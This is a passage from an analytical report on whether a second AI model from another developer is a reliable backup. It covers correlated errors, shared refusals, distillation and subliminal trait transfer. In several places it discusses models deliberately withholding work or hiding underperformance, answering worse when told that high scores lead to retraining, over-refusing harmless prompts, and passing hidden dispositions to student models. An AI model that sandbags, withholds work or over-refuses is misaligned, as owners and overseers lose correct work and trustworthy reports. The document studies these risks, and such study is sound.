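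Results varied widely around the average. In an earlier working paper, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, Lyon (2000) separated simple missiles from complex ones. He found no apparent saving on the simple ones. For the complex ones, having two makers sacrificed some economies of scale but sped up learning, and the average unit cost was lower by the seventh year. He left open whether this saving covered the cost of teaching the second company to build the missile, or made up for any loss of incentive to do research. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a paper from Virginia Tech, found that the government lost money on all four missiles it examined. Four is too few to overturn Lyon's finding, but the losses suggest that a buyer shouldn't count on savings in any particular case.

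An AI owner can't expect to benefit from learning that takes seven years, because developers replace their models much sooner, but it doesn't have to pay the first developer to teach the second. Lyon's finding about quality is probably more useful to an AI owner than his estimate of savings. The government tended to bring in another missile maker when it was unhappy with the first one's work, not when the first had failed to cut its costs, and dissatisfaction with quality is also the most likely reason to try a second model. But the Pentagon knew about the quality problems before it looked for another supplier, whereas the owner of a model that hides its underperformance might need the second model to discover the problem.

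### The factory behind the suppliers

In March 2011, an earthquake in north-eastern Japan shut down a factory in Naka where the chip maker Renesas made microcontrollers, the small computers that control a car's engine, brakes and other systems. Carmakers that bought their parts from separate companies discovered that many of those companies depended on Renesas. The factory didn't resume production until June. The earthquake also closed the only plant that made Xirallic, a pigment that gives car paint its sparkle, and several carmakers had to restrict orders for certain colours.

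These carmakers couldn't see who supplied their suppliers, which is the problem Titton's model of opaque supply chains describes. Having two sources for a brake unit doesn't help if both need the same chip.

With the F-35, the shared parts were known in advance. Sullivan reports that Pratt was responsible for components that would go on every aircraft, whichever engine it had, including the exhaust nozzles and, on the Marine Corps version, the fan that helps it land vertically. These common parts made the engines interchangeable, but a fault in one of them could have affected aircraft with GE's engine as well as those with Pratt's. Pratt's F-35 engine was also derived from the one it made for the F-22, another American fighter, so the two aircraft might have shared a fault despite being quite different otherwise.

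An owner of two AI models can ask both developers who hosts their models, where they bought training data and whether either trained its model on the other's outputs. Some developers will refuse to answer, as car suppliers often did when they considered their sources a trade secret. Even full answers might miss shared material that neither developer bought, such as text both collected from the public internet.

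When a shared parts supplier fails, the carmaker finds out. Its assembly line stops for lack of microcontrollers, and it traces the shortage back to the factory. If two models handle the same claims badly because of something in their shared training data, they still return an answer to every claim, so nothing prompts the owner to look for the cause.

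## Measured overlap in the errors and refusals of different developers' models

Researchers can measure how often separate systems fail together by giving them the same tasks with known answers. The standard experiment of this kind used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write separate versions of the same program, working independently. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 passed and then ran on one million random cases.

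Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, got more than 99.9 per cent of cases right. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. Drawing the programs from two universities didn't help much. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. By chance, both would have failed on the same case about twice, but this happened 325 times.

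Some of the shared failures occurred because four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The excess was smaller than among the students but still large. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the instructions, which were the same ones Knight and Leveson had used. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguous instructions.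 If Ron and colleagues are right, an owner may be able to reduce some overlap by rewriting its instructions, which is cheaper than adding a third model.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest counts for language models come from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score, and added a résumé-screening task of their own:

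| Dataset | Models | Items per model | Agreement when both err | If errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Résumé screening | 20 | 1,800 résumé-job pairs | – | – |

The random level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Agreement was above the random level for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5 per cent of the pairs on Helm. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

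Résumé scores have no single wrong answer for models to share, so Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand and measured how far each model's score was from the human rating. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between two models from different companies.

Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on shared errors by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a developer on Helm, where two models of average accuracy agreed on about 60 per cent of their shared errors, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed on about 74 per cent. On that test, an owner who picked two strong models from different developers would therefore have had more overlap than one who picked two average models from the same developer. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by only about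 5 points.

The random level is too low a baseline, though. It assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, but a good test question usually has one that attracts people who half understand the subject. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also objects to a flat one-in-three baseline because models favour options in certain positions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, allowed for overall skill and found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, but that pattern depended on a single small model.

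In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They used a better baseline, estimating how tempting the wrong answers were for each pair of models from the responses of the other 36. The pairs' errors still coincided more than this baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike. So tempting wrong answers don't explain all of the overlap, even for rather different models.

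Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program to measure how similar two models' writing is. If the program compresses two texts much better together than separately, the texts share patterns. Tieman and Markou then removed any similarity that remained after scrambling the characters, since it can't depend on word order or phrasing. An owner could run this check without knowing the right answers, although nobody has yet shown that picking models this way makes a better backup.

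Comparing the meaning of models' answers did not help, because the excess was about 0.14 for both the most similar and the least similar pairs. This limits what an owner can conclude from research on how alike models sound. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Tieman and Markou cite the *Artificial Hivemind* study, which found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Both studies are good reasons to expect little variety, but two models that sound different could still fail on the same tasks.

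### When twenty firms all say no

Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation, which resembles refusal more closely than wrong answers to test questions do, because an applicant needs only one firm to say yes.

In the simulation, each firm has a model rank the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, a given applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, chance of being rejected by all of them. When each firm instead used a model picked at random from the 20 in the study, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any firm. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75 per cent.

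Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants whom every firm rejected, but the share levelled off well above the 0.3 per cent expected if the models' decisions were independent. This looks like the common cause described earlier, with c at about 0.2. Adding firms makes almost no difference once the only applicants left are those whom every model ranks low. The share was somewhat higher when the firms used only the latest model from each of five companies than when they used random models.

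Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and twenty careful human recruiters would have turned many of them down too. So the 20 per cent is an upper limit on what the models' shared quirks could have caused. Refusals raise the same problem, since all the models may be right to refuse an owner's request.

### Whether the overlap grows as models improve

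Accuracy makes overlap hard to measure, because two good models will agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure that compares agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

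Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so the expected agreement is about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, the similarity is 0.10/0.35, or about 0.28. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two options count as partly agreeing even if their final answers differ.

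Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Using a model with a different architecture may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that a path that traps one model might not trap another built or trained differently. They expect models that use the Mamba architecture to make different errors from the usual transformers. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching to Mamba may not add much variety.

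The models in both 2025 studies are now old. The best recent evidence is in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models judge which of two answers was better, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the reference choice. Every group in the table judged the same 400 pairs of answers. The fourth column shows how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as the group, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ.

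| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The trend seems to have held, since the most accurate group also has the most correlated errors. But this compares strong and weak models at one time, not successive generations, and Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

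Using a leading model from a second developer brought no extra independence, which is the more worrying result for an owner. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, 0.40 among the three Gemini models, and 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. These figures imply that when one leading model misjudges a case, a leading model from another developer also misjudges it about 48 per cent of the time, and a small model about 43 per cent. The small models were wrong three times as often overall, so they would be a poor replacement on other cases, but they would have been at least as good a backup where a leading model failed.

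Part of the correlation might come from mistakes in the reference choices. If a reference is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. This affects accurate judges most because they make few other errors. Suppose 4 per cent of the references were wrong and each judge's own independent mistakes raised its measured error rate to 8 per cent. The judges' measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.48, even though their real mistakes were unrelated, so I don't think anyone should read the 0.56 as purely a measure of shared blind spots.

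On 300 further pairs from a safety dataset, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 fell to 71 per cent and their error correlation was 0.60. This could also be shared error, or the three models could have similar standards that differ from those behind the labels. But the Gemini models' correlation was 0.32, hardly higher than that of the small models.

Overlap is also high in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o (now an old model), Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Unexpected events cause some shared error, but they affect human forecasters too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

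### What the overlap costs an owner

How much this overlap matters depends mostly on whether the owner can recognise good work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. A majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, because models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, on average 87 per cent of the time. Using all the models instead of the best one would therefore have gained nearly 8 points for an owner who could spot the right answer, but would have lowered accuracy for an owner who relied on a vote.

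Voting does better in programming, but still much worse than it would if the models failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share fell below 30 per cent when the programs came from a single model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

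In the rerun of the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million cases, while a group of three failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed. A second or third source can therefore be well worth having even when a test has firmly rejected the hypothesis that the sources fail independently.

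Some owners will want to save effort by having the second model grade the first one's work. Kim and colleagues tested a range of models as judges, and each overrated models less accurate than itself. A judge marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Each judge also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their right answers wrong on the questions it got wrong itself. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one of their examples, a Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, but on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen scored 41 per cent and the Llama 51.

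An owner who uses a rival model to assess its own would do better to give both models the task separately and compare the results itself, or to check the rival's grading against a sample of work the owner has graded by hand. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to reveal the mistakes that judges share.

### Refusals of the same requests

Open refusals should be easier to study, because nobody needs to know the right answer to see that a model declined. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes counts for several models on the same 7,664 prompts. It separates refusals written by the model from requests stopped by the provider's filter before or while the model answers. Owners may experience the two as the same thing.

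Claude Opus 5 refused 790 prompts, and the provider's filter stopped another 794, so about 21 per cent of the prompts got no answer. Of the 794 filtered prompts, 517 had outside labels marking them as harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks on policy grounds, and two Gemini models had 38 and 19. These prompts came from tests meant to provoke refusals, so the rates would be much lower for an insurer's claims.

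Even so, the blocks show large differences between developers. If all 146 of GPT-5.6 Sol's blocks had fallen on prompts that Opus 5 left unanswered, they would have covered only 9 per cent of those prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol could also have written refusals, so the full overlap may be larger. The filter didn't stop any prompts sent to Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer as Opus 5. An owner blocked by a filter might therefore get the work done by another model from the same developer, if that model is capable enough and doesn't refuse the work itself.

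Totals like these can't show how often two models refuse the same request. Measuring that requires recording both models' responses to each request and counting the joint refusals.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) comes close to measuring shared refusals, because it compares models' responses to the same scenarios. Disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet exposed many unnecessary refusals, which shows that one model can serve as a check on another even when both come from the same developer. But the study concentrates on scenarios where models disagree, so it is poorly suited to measuring how often they refuse together.

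It also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. Frequent rule-breaking by all five was 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where they disagreed most, often because two of the rules conflicted. As with the missile program, some of the shared failures seem to come from the instructions.

Different developers' models also respond differently when a user argues. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in two sets of scenes where a user pushes back, only some of which called for a refusal. Anthropic's models gave way about 8 per cent of the time in the first set and 7 per cent in the second. The figures were 30 and 38 per cent for OpenAI's models, and 25 and 44 per cent for Google's. Whether a model warned the user or offered an alternative also depended heavily on its developer. Newer models gave way less often than older ones, so owners will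 probably be able to talk fewer models out of a refusal in future.

My best guess is that a second developer's model protects an owner better against refusals than the error figures suggest. Errors overlap heavily between developers, but filters and refusal habits seem to vary a lot. A second model wouldn't help with requests that every developer's policy forbids, and this remains a guess until someone counts how often both models refuse the same requests in the kind of work the owner does.

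### Why a shared mistake is not shared withholding

The error correlation of 0.56 is for honest mistakes, so we can't simply use it as ρ in the earlier formula, where ρ is the correlation for withholding. That correlation might be higher or lower than 0.56.

Overlap in withholding could be lower than overlap in errors if withholding depends on policies or aims that differ between developers, as refusals seem to. It could also be higher, because two models with quite different gaps in their knowledge might react to the same feature of a request, such as its subject or a sign that someone is testing them, and so withhold on the same tasks even though their ordinary mistakes rarely coincide. The error studies also cannot rule out that some of the wrong answers were deliberate, since they count deliberate and honest mistakes in the same way.

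Shared errors make shared withholding harder to detect. If a leading model is wrong in about half the cases where another developer's model is wrong, poor results from both are ordinary and give the owner little reason to suspect withholding. The overlap also shows that separately trained models can end up with the same flaws. That makes it more plausible that they could acquire the same tendency to withhold, but it doesn't show that they have.

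A more direct test would give two models the same questions twice, first under neutral conditions and then adding only a notice that high scores will lead to something the models might want to avoid, such as retraining. If a model reliably answers a question correctly without the notice and reliably misses it with the notice, it was able to answer it. The share of questions on which both models do this would be their joint rate of withholding, at least for that reason. The test would miss a model that holds back under both conditions, because its score wouldn't change.

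## Experiments on whether shared data and distillation pass on a model's dispositions

Two developers can unintentionally give their models the same tendency to withhold, because much of their training material comes from the same places. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. If experts on the web usually decline to discuss some subject, both developers' models could pick up the habit. Developers then pay people to compare answers, and train the model towards the preferred ones. If two developers hire the same firm to do this, and its raters favour caution on questions about medicines, both models will probably become cautious on those questions.

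Models also learn from other models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, note that models now write training text, filter web pages, pick the better of two answers and judge finished work. A developer might use a rival's model for any of these jobs, or collect its answers by accident because people post them online. Distillation is the deliberate training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

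To isolate the effect of shared web text or shared raters, an experimenter would have to train whole models with and without them. Distillation experiments take much less compute because they need only a teacher model, a student model and some prompts.

### What a student copies

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common distillation procedure. The developer collects prompts, gives each one to the teacher model and stores the answers. It may discard some answers before training the student model to reproduce the rest, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

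A student model trained only on a teacher's answers learns what the teacher writes but not why it writes it. If the teacher refuses 20 of 1,000 prompts, a developer that keeps those refusals gives the student 20 examples of refusing, while a developer that discards them as useless gives it none.

Poor work is harder to filter out of the training data. If the teacher deliberately gives mediocre answers on some kind of task, and the developer doesn't notice, the student may learn to treat such answers as correct. The student's poor answers would then make the teacher's look normal, even though the student isn't strictly withholding anything.

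### Refusals that students learned from examples

The most direct evidence comes from *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On subjects politically sensitive in China, R1 tends to give a stock answer favourable to the government, or occasionally to refuse outright. The researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 evaded. They then added some of its evasive answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples that others had used for distillation, and trained a Qwen model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, on the mixture.

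When 30 evasive answers made up about 3 per cent of the training data, the student evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It evaded 82 per cent with ten such answers, and 98.5 per cent with ten that all used the same refusal sentence. It also evaded questions on other sensitive subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so an owner who checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed the evasion.

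By contrast, DeepSeek's own students of R1 rarely copied its evasions. The company used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models, built on Qwen and Meta's Llama. These students evaded only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the prompts that R1 evaded, probably because very few of the examples were evasive. An owner whose question R1 had evaded could therefore almost always have got a reply from one of these students.

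V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training, evaded 13 per cent of the same prompts. R1 therefore seems to have acquired much of its tendency to evade after V3. DeepSeek then passed on R1's reasoning but little of that tendency.

The students may have kept more of the habit than these figures suggest. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party in a model labeled DeepSeek-R1-70B, apparently the larger Llama student. But its method searches specifically for refused topics, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter refusals.

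Developers can also deliberately transfer refusals from one model family to another. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a small model's refusal of harmful requests into two Llama models. With the best method, the Llama models complied with about 12 per cent of harmful requests after further training on other material. With a cruder method, the smaller one complied with 24 per cent, more than a model with ordinary safety training.

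Copied refusals may not last. In another comparison from the same paper, student models that learned from text the teacher had written complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests at first and 15.5 per cent after further training. Students that wrote their own text and had the teacher score it complied with 5.2 per cent after further training. A developer that distils a rival's model and then continues training it may erase some of what it copied.

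A student doesn't always learn its teacher's behavior. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly every request, including harmless ones. Its students learned to refuse harmful requests but didn't copy the teacher's excessive refusal of harmless ones. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's safe answers became less safe. It suggests that they copied surface features of the answers without learning what made a request harmful.

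An owner can't predict a student model's refusals from its teacher's, because the student's refusals depend heavily on which prompts the developer used, which answers it kept and what training followed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone who read the Taiwan examples could have seen the evasion in them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model. Because OpenAI no longer offers the training service they relied on, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download. It has five steps:

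1. The experimenters instruct a teacher to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter discards any answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the experimenters keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal.
5. As a control, they train another copy on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction.

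The effect appeared again, this time with politicians as well. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78 per cent of its replies, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Inspecting the data would have helped little. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

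But the results were uneven. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model, and nobody has established why.

Refusal habits can pass in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then had them answer only harmless prompts. Students built from the same models as their teachers took on up to 61 per cent of the weakening. The experiment made models refuse less, so it does not show that a tendency to withhold passes as easily.

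### Why a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, and largely failed to find it otherwise. Their explanation is that such a student starts training from the same place as its teacher did. In a simplified version, let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output moves when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is:

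dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student has a different base, its table is different and its step need not be related to d. Even with a shared base, the student may not move far enough for anyone to notice the trait.

Later experiments mostly support the limit but show that it isn't absolute. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a teacher model could pass on the skill of counting letters through its answers to unrelated instructions. A student built from the teacher's own Qwen model improved from about 27 per cent accuracy to as much as 60. A student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 for its control, although the Nemotron student reached 81 per cent when trained directly on letter counting.

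Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what it is about a shared base that matters. They used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, with versions that differ in the random values from which training began, the order of the data, or the data themselves. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and measured the gain among those students:

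| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting values and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

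Transfer was statistically detectable in every combination, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary. But transfer was far weaker without a shared base, and the last column overstates transfer in the weak cases because it leaves out students that didn't beat the controls. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training the student for so long that its language was damaged.

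The limit applied much less when the student was trained on more than text. In other experiments, the student generated the text and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the smaller models a shared base gave no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer may not have been hidden, because the probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of this training, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. A developer can get full probabilities from its own models or from published weights, but a rival that uses a commercial service will normally get only text.

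*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the weaker transfer between models. The internal pattern that represents a trait in one model helps to predict that model's own number sequences more reliably than another model's. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different base models when the data were numbers. Other researchers have passed preferences between model families through filtered prose, but later work attributes this to faint traces of the preference that the filter missed and a careful reader can often find, which would make it ordinary distillation.

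Researchers also dispute whether the effect depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that restricts how a model's parameters can change. Feng and colleagues at first found a large difference. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the most restrictive adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose parameters could all change freely. But unrestricted students also acquired the preference when they had far more data. Tang and colleagues likewise found transfer without LoRA.

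A developer that trains on millions of another model's answers can't assume that ordinary training methods will keep its own model from picking up the other's dispositions. Most rival developers have better protection because they trained their own base models. The danger is greater for an owner whose two suppliers both adapted the same published model.

### How common distillation between developers is

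In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the developers mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

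Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide to provide the reward for training another model. A rival trained this way could take on Claude's standards without copying any of its text, much as two developers' models could take on the same standards if both developers hired the same raters.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, it told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI also described a shift to multi-stage pipelines that combine model-written text, data cleaning and training on preferences.

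Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) describes a later, larger claim. In a report of 10 September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. Two days earlier, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency had named six Chinese developers that they said had been extracting material from American models since 2024.

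China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless. It described distillation as a common practice through which models learn from one another and said that American companies do it too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The accused companies had given no official answer by July, according to Воробьева (2026) in *В Китае отвергли обвинения в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-технологий*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

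Anthropic bases its claims on account records, network addresses and payment patterns that outsiders can't check, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many were used to train a finished model. But an owner judging whether rival models are independent doesn't need to decide who broke the rules, because the accusers and the ministry agree that developers train on one another's outputs.

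Some of this borrowing may be indirect. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that developers abroad have bought logs of legitimate customers' conversations with American models. It also relays a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If that claim and Anthropic's claims about Moonshot are both right, Inkling could have learned something from Claude even if Thinking Machines never used it.

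### Detecting a teacher from the student's behaviour

Rawat and colleagues have tried to identify a model's teacher without relying on its developer's account. They compare the suspected student with an earlier model from the same line, and measure how much better the newer model predicts each candidate teacher's text. Suppose the average prediction error falls from 1.4 to 1.0 on teacher A's text, and from 0.9 to 0.8 on teacher B's. The newer model still predicts B's text better, but only because that text is easier to predict. The larger improvement on A's text suggests that A is the teacher.

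They tested the method on 19 student models they had distilled themselves, and it picked the right teacher out of four every time. Looking only at the newer model's penalties failed every time for two of the three teachers. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the method's best match was DeepSeek-R1.

This is evidence of distillation between two developers, but not proof of a direct link, because R1 and QwQ might have shared a teacher. Rawat and colleagues describe the lineages of today's models as "deeply entangled", but they assume at most one teacher per student. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has its own dispute with DeepSeek, so the study isn't fully independent.

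Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others without it, to learn how the two kinds differ. Their test then detected every distilled model it was tested on, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but they used only one teacher and one type of small student. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looks for simpler clues, such as a model wrongly claiming to be Claude or GPT. An owner could run that check in an afternoon, but a developer could train a model not to make such claims.

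### What an owner would need to know about lineage

The owner should first check which base model each AI was built on, since a hidden trait passes most easily between models that share one. Brand names can hide a shared base. *ThinkSafe* (2026) treats Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as members of different families, but DeepSeek built the second on an earlier Qwen model. An owner that bought one of each would have models from two developers, but both models would descend from Qwen.

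The owner should then ask which models wrote or graded the training material, on what subjects, and whether the developer removed refusals. If the developer borrowed only a teacher model's solutions to coding problems, its own model probably won't have copied the teacher's refusals about insurance claims. Anthropic expects models distilled from Claude to lose its safeguards. That worries Anthropic, but such a model might also do legitimate work that Claude refuses. The owner should be more suspicious if the developer used a rival's answers to the kind of task the owner wants done, because those could include deliberately poor answers.

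The owner also needs to know which model answers its requests. Exame reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. If so, an owner that compared Kimi with Claude would sometimes have been comparing Claude with itself. If Anthropic had cut off Moonshot's access, the backup might have failed for those requests too.

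If the developers won't say, the detection methods may not help, because they need the probabilities that a model gives to text, and many commercial services don't provide them. An owner can still collect the requests that its first model withheld and send them to the second. *R1dacted* did this with R1's students and found that the students answered nearly all of the requests, which their lineage alone would not have suggested. This test works only for withholding that the owner can recognise, and its result can go out of date quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

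## Experiments on collusion and mutual protection among models

Two models that share no ancestor could still withhold work together if each responds to the other. Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about this mostly from theory. Researchers have since put models into simulated markets, contract negotiations and office tasks where they could help or exploit one another. Many of these experiments are about prices, because economists already had a standard market for testing pricing programs.

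### How pricing programs learned not to compete

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that set their prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out different actions and gradually learns which ones pay best. In their market, each seller's product costs 1 to make, and the share of customers who buy it depends on every seller's price:

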